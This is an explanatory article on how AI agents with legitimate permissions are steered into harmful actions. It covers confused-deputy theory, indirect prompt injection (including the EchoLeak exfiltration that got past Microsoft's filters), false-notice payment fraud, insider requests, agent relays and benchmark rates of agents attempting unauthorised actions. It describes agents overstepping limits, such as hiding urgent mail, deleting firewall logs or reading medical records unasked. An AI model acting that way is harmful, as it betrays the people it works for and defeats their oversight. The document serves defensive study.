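# Security risks of AI agents that hold legitimate permissions

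## What does it mean to abuse an agent's legitimate permissions?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, databases or payment software. Companies use agents to sort mail, answer customers, write code and process invoices. This work requires permissions, such as an account on the mail server, the right to edit certain records, and sometimes the right to prepare or send payments. These permissions create a security problem because someone who can influence what an agent reads can often influence what it does. The agent may then cause a loss using only the access its owner deliberately gave it.

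### The parts of an agent and its access

Engineers have no settled definition of an AI agent, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives a working one: a system that pursues goals for a user using external tools. Four parts matter for security. The language model reads and produces text, including requests to run a particular tool with particular inputs. The tools are programs that search a mailbox, change a database entry or submit a payment. Memory holds notes and earlier results for use in later steps or on later days. Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens the tools use to log in to other systems. A program called the harness connects these parts in a loop: the model requests an action, a tool performs it, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next action. Unlike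 a conventional payment program, which follows steps a developer wrote in advance, an agent picks its steps as it runs, partly based on text that has just arrived from outside.

Every action also has a principal, the person, organisation or program whose authority it relies on. Delegation means giving an agent some of that authority so that it can act on the principal's behalf. Organisations usually delegate in one of three ways.

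Under delegated access, the agent acts for a user who has signed in, and the mail server or database applies that user's permissions. In its guidance to developers, Microsoft prefers this arrangement for data that belongs to a user, because the agent cannot access more than the user can. Some organisations instead give the agent an employee's login. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that nobody reading the logs can then tell the agent's actions from the employee's.

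An agent can instead have its own identity, with its own account, permissions and log entries. Security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend this in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, and advise developers to give each agent unique keys or certificates. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes a version in which the identity lasts only for a single task or session.

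The remaining option is a shared service account, a login that belongs to software rather than a person and is used by several programs or people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how developers typically create long-lived credentials for these accounts, embed them in configuration files and attach standing permissions that nobody reviews. An agent makes this worse because it chooses its actions from inputs the developer never saw and can pass work to other agents. If something goes wrong, the organisation may know which agent acted but not who is accountable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes this failure partly to shared credentials.

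### An example: the payables agent

Suppose a manufacturing company runs an agent in its accounts payable department. The agent has its own identity. It reads the mailbox that suppliers write to, updates supplier records and prepares payments. It cannot send money, because a clerk has to release each payment.

An attacker emails the company, posing as a supplier it has used for years, says the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent classifies the email as a change of details and replaces the account number in the supplier's record. The database accepts the change because the agent's account has permission to edit supplier records. A week later, the real supplier sends an invoice. The agent matches it to a purchase order and prepares a payment using the account number on record. The clerk sees a familiar name, an expected amount and an invoice that matches the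 order, and releases the payment to the attacker's account.

This kind of fraud is much older than AI agents. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* describes a scheme that targets people who carry out legitimate requests to transfer funds, often through a real email account that the criminal has taken over. According to the FBI, business email compromise accounted for $3 billion of reported losses in 2025, second only to investment fraud. That figure covers all forms of the fraud and does not show how often an agent was involved. In the invented case, the agent replaces the employee who would once have read the email and typed in the new number.

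Several things at the company worked as they should:

- Nobody altered the model, and it handled the notice in the way its owner had set out for such notices.
- Nobody stole a password or key, whether the agent's or the clerk's.
- The mail, database and payment software had no flaw that the attacker exploited.
- The permission check gave the correct answer, since the agent was entitled to edit supplier records.

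The company had no step for verifying that the supplier had really sent the notice. A permission check establishes only who may edit a record, so it could not show whether the new contents were true. The database would have accepted the edit under any of the three kinds of access. Delegated access would have logged it under an employee's name, and a shared service account would have logged it under a name that identifies nobody.

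The company arguably gave its agent too much power. Microsoft sells a payables agent with narrower permissions. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, it reads PDF invoices from a mailbox, matches them to known vendors and drafts purchase invoices under its own user identity. A person must approve each new vendor record and each conversion of a draft into a purchase invoice. Microsoft also advises customers not to give vendors the address of the mailbox the agent monitors, so that employees see invoices first and can look for fraud. Similar precautions would have made the invented attack harder. So would following the FBI's long-standing advice, in *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*, to verify any change in bank details and telephone the person who asks for a payment. But even if the company should have permitted less, the edit fell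 within what it did permit, and any agent useful for this job will hold some permission that a well-informed liar can exploit.

### Misuse within authority

The payables case is misuse within authority, meaning an action that every permission check allows but that no one entitled to make the decision wanted. An investigator can look up the permissions in the access control system. What the company wanted is mostly unrecorded, so the investigator has to work it out from the task, company policy and facts such as where the supplier really banks.

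*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines "capability misuse" as an action that the agent has permission to take but that does not serve its objective, given the steps so far, even though the run of steps as a whole still does. The paper expresses the judgments of the action and of the whole run as two functions that return 1 for yes and 0 for no. In its example, a user asks a cooking assistant for some recipes. The assistant searches the recipe database and then also queries the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. It has permission to read both, and it is still looking for recipes, but the request did not call for medical data.

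If the second function also returns 0, the failure is "task drift". *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes task drift from capability misuse using the example of an agent that is assigned to free up storage space and deletes the company's production database. The deletion is capability misuse if the agent was still trying to free up space, and task drift if it had adopted destruction as its goal. Both are misuse within authority, because the permission check passes in either case.

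The payables agent doesn't fit neatly into these categories. Updating the bank details serves its task if the notice is genuine and defeats it if the notice is false, so a judge who knew only what the agent knew would probably approve the update. The term "authority confusion", from *AIRGuard* (2026), describes the agent's error better. It refers to an agent treating content influenced by an attacker as sufficient justification for an action with real effects. An email address or bank account number can be correctly written and appear in a document the agent has read, but still belong to someone who should receive nothing.

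Misuse within authority can happen without an attacker, unlike authority confusion, which involves one by definition. The cooking assistant overreached on its own, and agents also do damage when they misread an ordinary request. The cases that matter most for security are those where someone deliberately steers the agent.

### Other routes to the same loss

The attacker could have obtained the same money in other ways, and the company would then need a different repair.

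| Route | What the attacker does | What the company has to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse within authority | Sends a false notice, on which the agent edits the record | The way it accepts changes to bank details |
| Tampered model | Corrupts the model or its training data so that it favours the attacker's account | The model, which it must replace or retrain |
| Stolen credential | Copies the agent's key and edits the record directly, without the agent | The key, which it must revoke |
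| Software flaw | Exploits a bug that lets an outsider edit supplier records | The faulty program |

Published threat lists draw similar distinctions. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) distinguishes an agent that uses its legitimate authority in an unintended way, which it classes under the older term "confused deputy", from a stolen token that an attacker replays elsewhere. It treats privilege escalation, in which an agent gains permissions beyond those its task requires, as a further threat. Dantuluri and Sundi both work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents, though the distinction does not depend on its product. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a talk on the ten leading agent risks compiled by the security organisation OWASP, also lists the misuse of legitimate tools separately from identity abuse and from unexpected code execution. It includes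 under tool misuse harmful sequences of actions that stay "in policy" and run with the right permissions.

Real attacks often combine these routes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. These actions happen under a trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a compromised tool can run malicious code and can also insert text directly into the model's working context. The payables fraud might begin outside the company, with a stolen password to the supplier's real mailbox. In mixed cases like these, the harmful step is misuse within authority if the agent took it with permissions its owner had granted,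 however the attack began.

Another common starting point is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them. This works because a language model receives both its owner's instructions and outside material as text, with no reliable barrier between them.

*A2AS* (2025) describes a version of the payables fraud in which an attacker hides an instruction inside a normal-looking invoice, and the assistant replaces the vendor's bank account number with the attacker's. *GreyZone* (2026) includes a similar test of a banking assistant made up of several cooperating agents. The testers registered an invoice from a vendor named Contoso Ltd, with text in the invoice note meant to redirect the payment, and then asked the assistant to pay the bill. In one run the assistant retrieved the invoice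 and selected a different payee, Alice, which shows that the redirection can happen but not how often it does.

The false notice in the main example probably asked the company to update its records, in the same words an honest supplier that had changed banks would use. It contained no hidden command, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would have little to find. An injected instruction differs little from a plain lie here, and a company that defends only against injection can still be deceived by the lie.

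### Who the attacker aims at, and what a defender can watch

The target may be a person who relies on the agent. In agent-mediated deception, an attacker manipulates an agent so that it misleads that person. The clerk, for example, released the payment because the agent had prepared it and all the information on the screen was consistent. Sotiropoulos gives a more direct example. An attacker plants a false entry in the memory that an assistant uses to check payments against policy requirements. The assistant then reports to a finance operator that a supplier payment meets the requirements, and the operator approves a fraudulent payment.

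The target may also be a trusted process, a series of steps in an organisation whose output later steps accept without rechecking. If the manufacturing company dropped the clerk and paid all approved invoices in a nightly batch, the false account number would pass from the supplier record into the payment file without deceiving anyone, because no person would look at it. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the later steps belong to other agents, which have come to rely on the procurement agent's output. The original payables fraud targeted both the trusted process that produced the supplier record and the clerk who relied on that record.

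To detect such an attack, a defender can monitor the agent, the data and the user. They can record which tools the agent runs and which records it changes, and trace where information came from and where it goes. They can also record who requested the work and who approved it, because the person directing the agent may be an insider. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an employee who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent's permissions allow both, so it installs the patch and deletes the evidence in the logs.

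Official work on all three is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes exploring how to tell agents from people, link an agent to the user who delegated to it, log its actions and track the sources of the data it uses. The institute is seeking comments from industry on the paper, which sets no requirements. In the payables case, the agent's record would show a permitted edit to a supplier's details, and the user's record would show a clerk releasing a payment for a genuine invoice. Only the history of the account number would show that it came from an unverified email.

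## Why does access control let a harmful action through?

Access control is the part of a computer system that allows or refuses each attempt to read, change or run something. It usually relies on access lists, which record which accounts may use each file, database or tool, and what they may do with it. The payables agent's edit went through because the agent's account was on such a list. Engineers encountered the same problem in the late 1970s, in an ordinary program that ran exactly as coded.

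### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norman Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a true story, with only inessential details changed, about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
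2. Tymshare's engineers wanted statistics on which features of the programming language people used, so they changed the compiler to record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To make this possible, they gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.
3. The same directory held BILL, the file with the company's billing information.
4. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output.
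5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested write access. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and opened the file.
6. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information, and Tymshare lost it.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse file names outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and engineers would have to update the compiler whenever they added another. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its new permission.

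Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It needed its own permission to record statistics and the customer's permission to write debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which one it was using. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that has more authority than the party asking it to act and is misled into using that authority on the party's behalf.

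The compiler was vulnerable to this because its authority was ambient. It could use that authority just by naming a file, without showing on whose behalf or for what purpose. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare ambient authority to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. People in that world cannot use one key for their own errands and another for a client's.

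Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. But some programs soon needed more than two, and the command covered only file permissions. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are references that identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. The customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a customer who has no capability for BILL cannot direct the compiler to it.

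### What an access list leaves out

An access list check uses only the account making the request, the resource and the operation. At Tymshare these were the compiler, BILL and "write". They would have been the same if an administrator authorized to change BILL had asked the compiler to write its output there.

Close argues in *ACLs don't* that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two principals take part, because necessary information, such as a customer's identity, is lost between one message and the next. Close traces two kinds of attack on websites to this error. In one, cross-site request forgery, a malicious page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, and that site accepts the request as the visitor's own.

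AI agents add more parties to a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requests a task, the program that chooses the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. Developers can restore some of the missing information by passing the user's identity along with each request, as delegated access does. The service can then check whom the agent is acting for, but not why it is acting.

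The reason for an action is hard to recover even with a full record of what happened. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) describes a hospital physician who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the physician also owns. The physician may send it to get a diagnosis, which US medical privacy rules allow, or to earn the fee. The transfer looks the same either way. The paper defines an action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose, so an auditor would need to know the physician's plan, which the auditor cannot see.

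An auditor can sometimes rule out a purpose. If the physician sent the record before taking the X-ray, the practice had nothing to examine, so the transfer could not have been for treatment. To reach that conclusion, the auditor needs to know the order of events and how the treatment works, and an access list contains neither.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) proves a stricter limit for purpose rules that forbid an agent's disclosures from depending on information outside its purpose. A scheduling assistant, for example, may reveal when someone is free, but the times it offers must not depend on why the person is busy at other times. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of such a rule, because each run looks compliant unless it is compared with another.

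### Four requirements for a secure action

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, published in March 2026, sets out what a fuller check would have to consider. It groups this information into an "execution context", written as

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S_auth, G).

Here p is the user's request, Tr is the run so far (each action and its result), M is the agent's memory and E is the state of outside systems such as a shopping cart. S_auth is the set of sources that have proved their identity, such as a signed-in user. G is the permission graph, which represents ordinary access control. Its points are users, files, databases, websites and the agent itself, and R is the set of permitted connections. If the pair (user A, calendar A) is in R, user A may open that calendar. A conventional permission check therefore uses only G, one of the six parts of the context.

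The framework counts an action as secure only if it meets four requirements. The examples of breaches all involve a cooking assistant.

| Property | Requirement | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The request is acceptable, and the run as a whole still serves it | The user orders ingredients, and the assistant starts shopping for a pan |
| Action alignment | Each action serves the request | The user wants recipe ideas, and the assistant records the conversation in the room |
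| Source authorisation | Instructions come from authenticated sources | Text on a recipe website determines which payment card the assistant uses |
| Data isolation | Information goes only where the permission graph allows | The assistant mentions one user's grocery budget to another user |

The paper also turns Hardy's problem into a condition on the graph. A confused deputy occurs when an agent uses a resource for a signed-in user and

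(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

The condition is that the user has no permission to use the resource and the agent does. Suppose an employee asks a company's agent to show everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the human resources database, so (employee, database) is not in R. The agent has access because it performs administrative tasks, so (agent, database) is in R. The request comes from the agent's account, which is on the database's access list, so the database returns the salaries. The agent should have used the employee's permissions, under which the query would have failed.

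The paper classes this as a breach of source authorisation, which fits poorly with its own definition because the employee has signed in and is therefore an authenticated source. Data isolation fits better, at least if the graph also forbids passing salary information from the database to the employee.

The condition also covers some harmless actions. Tymshare's customers had no permission to write to STAT, but the compiler legitimately recorded statistics there when they ran it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a similar definition and adds that the deputy must act because of the user's request. This doesn't exclude the statistics either, because the compiler recorded them in response to a customer's request to run it. Companies often build deputies so that people can get a limited service from a resource they may not access directly.

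### When the user has permission too

Suppose the user is a human resources manager who is allowed to see every salary. The manager asks the agent to summarise the morning's email. One message from an outsider contains text that leads the agent to fetch the salary table. Both (manager, database) and (agent, database) are in R, so the confused-deputy condition is false. Delegated access would not prevent this, because the database would apply the manager's permissions, which include salaries.

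The query would violate action alignment, because fetching salaries does not help summarise email. It would also violate source authorisation, because the instruction came from an outsider. The framework defines indirect prompt injection as a violation of both properties. If the agent had fetched the table without being prompted by the email, it would still have violated action alignment, but not source authorisation. Sending the table to the outsider would also violate data isolation.

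Some researchers would still call the manager's agent a confused deputy. Dantuluri and Sundi require only that injected content lead an authorised agent to serve an attacker's goal. The disagreement is about whose permissions to compare with the agent's. The framework uses those of the signed-in user. The email's author has no right to see salaries, so the condition is met if the author's permissions are used instead.

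The framework is weak where the source of an instruction matters most. Its combined formula accepts an instruction from an unauthenticated source if the resulting action serves the user's request. This exception is reasonable because a user who asks the agent to follow an online recipe wants it to act on the recipe's instructions. But the formula already requires every action to serve the request, so any action that meets this requirement also qualifies for the exception, and the rule about sources excludes nothing further. The choice of payment card satisfies the formula, although the paper calls it a violation. The false notice to the payables agent also satisfies it if updating a supplier's details counts as serving the task.

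### What a checker would need to know

The framework is a specification, not an installable detector. It relies on five "oracle functions", which resemble the idealised components that cryptographers use to state what a protocol should achieve. One extracts the objective from the user's request. Two judge whether the run and the latest action serve that objective. Another identifies which inputs acted as instructions for an action, and the last traces each input to its source. The paper assumes these functions give correct answers and leaves open how to build them.

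Existing substitutes are imperfect. Researchers can only roughly estimate which inputs influenced a model's output. Developers can ask a model which instructions it followed, but its answer may be a plausible explanation invented afterward. A second language model can judge whether an action serves the request, but its judgments may be inconsistent, and an attacker may be able to manipulate them.

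The paper illustrates the drawbacks of rough substitutes with results from AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents under attack. A detector for injected instructions reduced the success rate of attacks by 86 percent, and a filter that limited the available tools reduced it by 88 percent. Defences that only marked outside text or repeated the user's request reduced it by at most 28 percent. The detector also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0 to 41.5 percent. The paper attributes the better results to checks on whether inputs and tool calls fit the task. This explanation is debatable for the detector, because the paper elsewhere classes tools that scan incoming text as checks on sources.

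Even perfect oracles would miss some attacks, because the function that evaluates an action receives only the action, the run so far and the objective, and none of these would show that the notice to the payables agent was false. The paper derives its four properties from 87 earlier papers and does not claim that they cover every attack. It also assumes a single agent working for a single user, and does not settle how the context should pass between agents.

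### A test of agent frameworks

Developers usually build agents with an agent framework, a software library that connects a language model to tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. The paper distinguishes capability gates from per-call authorisation. A capability gate determines which tools an agent can use (Hardy uses "capability" in a different sense). Per-call authorisation determines whether the agent may make a particular call with particular values, such as a refund of a given amount to a given account.

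All three products had capability gates, which limit the tools an agent can call, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy. LangChain looks up the tool that the model requested, usually checks that the inputs have the right format, and runs it. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and passes the model's values to it. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the available actions and the scope of the access key, but within those limits its public code forwards the amounts and customer details that the model supplies. Developers can add stricter checks, so the finding applies only to the default behavior.

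Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem using LangChain and a mock payment system. LangChain was given a fixed tool call, in place of a manipulated model's output, to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call, and the account changed. Mellafe Zuvic then sent the same call through a gate called ScopeGate, which refused it because the new account was not on a list of verified accounts. In a companion test, LlamaIndex also ran such a call by default.

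ScopeGate checks each call without using a language model. It allows a call only if the policy covers the tool, all restricted values are on the approved lists, any payment is below a ceiling, and the call carries a key to prevent accidental repetition where one is required. It also refuses any call that causes an error. The policy must come from people or systems that the model cannot influence, because an attacker who can steer the model could otherwise add an account to an approved list.

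The gate refused all 48 hand-written attempts to get around it. An earlier version had failed when a payment amount was not a number, a flaw that Mellafe Zuvic found and fixed. In another test, a language model acting as the attacker revised its approach over 40 rounds, using the gate's reasons for each refusal. The gate refused all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. The gate also refused all 10 unauthorised payouts attempted by an agent built on Latam-GPT and, in a separate check, allowed all 10 legitimate calls.

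The gate's own designer ran these tests, and they were small. The perfect scores are also unsurprising, since any account missing from the list fails the check. Maintaining the list is the difficult part, because a supplier's genuine new account would also fail until someone verified it. The gate would still allow a payment made for a bad reason if the account was listed and the amount was below the ceiling.

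The study also includes a companion test of how often 27 models attempt unauthorised actions. The injected text presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, of the kind companies might use for high-volume work, attempted the action in 60.3 percent of trials on average, compared with 18.9 percent for 15 flagship models. GPT-4o mini attempted it every time, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7 percent of trials when the injected request was crude and in 45.9 percent when it appeared to belong to the task. The test environment blocked the actions, so these figures measure attempts, not successful thefts. They cover models released by mid-2026.

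### Deputies that are confusable by nature

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models cannot be repaired the way Tymshare could have repaired its compiler. David C, who directs the centre's research on platforms, calls the models "inherently confusable" deputies.

SQL injection is an old attack on websites in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a name, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next small piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can label outside material as data or train a model to give it less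 weight, but these methods only reduce the chance that the model will follow an instruction in that material.

David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who can influence the model's input can use any tool the model can use, and to limit the damage with ordinary code that does not depend on the model's judgment. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the job may be unsuitable for a language model. The post also recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In effect, this applies the confused-deputy condition to the author of the text. The manager's agent would lose access to salaries when it opened the outsider's email. But an agent that reads suppliers' messages would also lose the right to edit supplier records, which may be the job the company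 bought it to do.

Because of how language models work, David C sees a strong possibility that their confusability will never be completely fixed. One model attempted no unauthorised actions in Mellafe Zuvic's companion test, but this does not refute the claim, because a low failure rate on known attacks does not guarantee that a model will resist new ones. Training probably contributes to the problem too. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so an agent may accept a request from another agent that lacks permission to make it. Better training could reduce that tendency without creating a firm boundary between instructions and data.

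### Is this merely excess permission?

Much of the evidence supports the objection that all these agents simply have too much access, and that companies should follow the long-established principle of least privilege. Under this principle, each program gets only the access its job requires. Tymshare's compiler needed to write to one file in SYSX but received permission to write to all of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which 6 agents chose a tool with more privileges than necessary in over 30 percent of cases. The salary query would also have failed under delegated access.

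If Tymshare had limited the compiler to STAT, the bills would have been safe, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the debugging file. The compiler needed access to STAT to do its job, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too. Miller and colleagues tell a simplified version in which the compiler is supposed to write to the billing file. They say that the compiler had the right access and used it "for the wrong purpose".

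Hardy's capabilities would protect STAT from that trick, because the customer would hold no capability for STAT and so could not hand one over, but they do not prevent every confused-deputy attack. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk give what they believe is the first formal definition of a program that is safe from these attacks. For each protected location, the attacker either cannot affect what the program writes there or could have written the same thing directly. They describe a program that copies a value from a place the attacker can edit to a place only the program can edit. The program holds the correct capability and writes to the correct location, but the attacker has chosen the content. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities allow this attack. A system that tracks where each value came from can stop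 it.

The manager's agent arguably had excess permission too, since summarising email doesn't require salary data. Granting access separately for each task would help, but the system granting it would need information about the task, which an access list doesn't contain, and would have to estimate what access the task requires. That estimate may be too narrow or too broad. Some tasks, such as updating suppliers' bank details, also require the same permission that the attacker wants to exploit, however narrowly the company defines it.

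## How is an agent steered without breaking into its model?

To exploit an agent's legitimate permission, an attacker has to influence how the agent uses it. This doesn't require access to the model, its training or its passwords. An agent reads messages and records from many people, takes requests from its users and often receives work from other agents, and an attacker can use any of these to influence what it does next. Agents also overstep when nobody is attacking, and the logs can look much the same as those from an attack.

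### Instructions in material the agent reads

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls some text that the agent will read, such as an email, a shared document or a comment in a code repository, and needs no account at the company. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A marketing email in the inbox contains text telling the assistant to mark a separate message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant has permission to mark messages as read because sorting mail is part of its job, and the log records one more message marked as read.

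EchoLeak is a documented vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant that draws on a user's work mail and files. Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that an outsider with no login could extract data by sending a single crafted email. Its catalogue number is CVE-2025-32711, and its severity score is 9.3 out of 10. According to Willison (2025), the security group Aim Labs reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025, and the fix was reaching customers in June.

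EchoLeak followed a pattern that Willison had already seen in a dozen products. The attacker's text enters the model's working context together with the user's private data. The text leads the model to put some of that data into the address of a web link, and when something requests that address, the data reaches the attacker's server. Usually the user has to click the link, but EchoLeak required no action from the user. Reddy and Gujral found that it got past both Microsoft's classifier for recognising injected instructions and its feature for removing links.

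Copilot read the user's data with permission it properly held. It needed no separate permission to send that data to strangers, because the link in its answer served as a sink (any place data can be sent or written). A log of file access would therefore show Copilot opening material that its user was entitled to see. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had used the flaw, so EchoLeak shows that the route worked against a widely used product, but not that anyone lost data through it.

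Injected text has become harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that attackers could once put commands in a Wikipedia article and models would often obey them. As models improved, attackers began to write text that looks like office correspondence. In an example that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, an email about a company restructuring lists several believable chores, then claims that the assistant has full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the email worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source about a new employee process. That rate applies only to this email and this request, which was unusually helpful to the attacker.

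### False facts with no instruction

The restructuring email told the assistant what to do, but the false notice to the payables agent only had to state that a supplier had changed banks. An attacker using this second method supplies a false claim about the business and needs to know enough about the company to make it believable. The agent uses only the permission its job requires, and the log shows an edit to a supplier's record after a notice from that supplier, as it would for a genuine change.

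Filters that look for commands do badly here because the only harmful thing about the notice is that it is false. OpenAI similarly says that, against more developed attacks, filters that sort incoming text into malicious and ordinary have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

A company could tell its agent to disregard every claim in outside material, but then the agent would also disregard the true ones. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email whose sender requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores such claims will fail to act on real approvals.

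Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two of Meta's filters, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. One claimed authority, for example by stating that company policy had already authorised the assistant to send acknowledgments. The other did not, and might say only that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers measured how often each filter rated a randomly chosen email that claimed authority as more suspicious than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

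The test put the filters at a disadvantage, because Meta built them to recognise injected commands and they received only the email, not what the user had authorised. Many emails in both groups also invited a reply, so they did not consist only of false facts, as the bank notice did. Still, a company that relies on such a filter should expect little protection from it against a false claim of approval.

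Training the model to resist injection did not solve the problem either. In the same study, the user asked an assistant only to summarise mail. With Llama 3.3 70B, the assistant still replied to 54.0 percent of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8 percent of the neutral ones. With SecAlign, a version of the model with extra training against injection, it replied to 88.2 and 85.1 percent respectively. The claim of authority added only three or four percentage points, so most of the failures came from treating an invitation to reply as permission.

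Yet neither model sent any email that an attacker wanted when tested on a separate collection of about 4,300 injections written by people. The models were told to summarise the mail and flag anything suspicious. SecAlign flagged only 54.6 percent of the injections, while the original model flagged 89.8 percent. Both models are well behind today's best, but the contrast with the earlier results shows why a good score against hidden commands is little evidence that a model will resist ordinary-looking requests.

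### A request from an insider

An employee with few privileges can steer an agent just by asking. In the patching scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, the attacker is an employee outside the privileged IT group who only has to ask the update agent openly to delete the firewall logs. The agent can delete them because the company gave it broad write access across the file system for installing patches.

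This meets the confused-deputy condition because the agent has permission to delete the logs and the employee who asked does not. Delegated access would have blocked the deletion. Without it, the agent's record shows the deletion under the agent's name, during a maintenance job. An investigator can trace it to the employee only if the company also recorded who made the request and what it said.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how agents handle an authorised request and an unauthorised one in the same message. In 100 simulated cases, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email and asked an assistant both to do an internal task that its user had authorised, such as creating a ticket, and to send the outsider a message, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user had also stated that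 external messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12 percent for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Much of the failure therefore came from limits that the user had not stated.

Agents also complied less often with unauthorized requests from people they had dealt with before. In another 300 scenarios, a user let someone make one kind of request, and that person then asked for something outside it. With no earlier dealings, the three models tested complied in 29.9 to 36.2 percent of cases. After one to ten ordinary requests, the rate was 7.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24.2 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 24.5 percent for GPT-5.4. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that a patient attacker could reverse this effect by using early requests to shape what the agent treats as normal.

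A model that resists injection may still comply with a bad request from its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. But in tests of coding and computer use, run without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. Those requests were not designed to imitate employees exceeding their role, but an insider's request would also reach the model as an instruction from its user.

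### A relay between agents

Companies often divide work among several agents. One of them, the orchestrator, plans the task and hands parts of it to others. Surapani and colleagues describe how an outsider's text can travel through such a system to a payment service:

1. A user asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. The orchestrator reads a message containing text from an untrusted source.
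3. The text asks for an action, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent, without the restriction that the user had authorised reading only.
5. A tool receives a valid credential and carries out the action.
6. The service at the end confirms who is calling, but cannot tell that the outsider's text caused the request.

The attacker controls one message, as in EchoLeak, but can now reach permissions that the agent reading it may not have. The decisive error is at the fourth step, where permission to read becomes permission to pay. This breaks the rule of attenuation, under which each handover may narrow delegated authority but never widen it.

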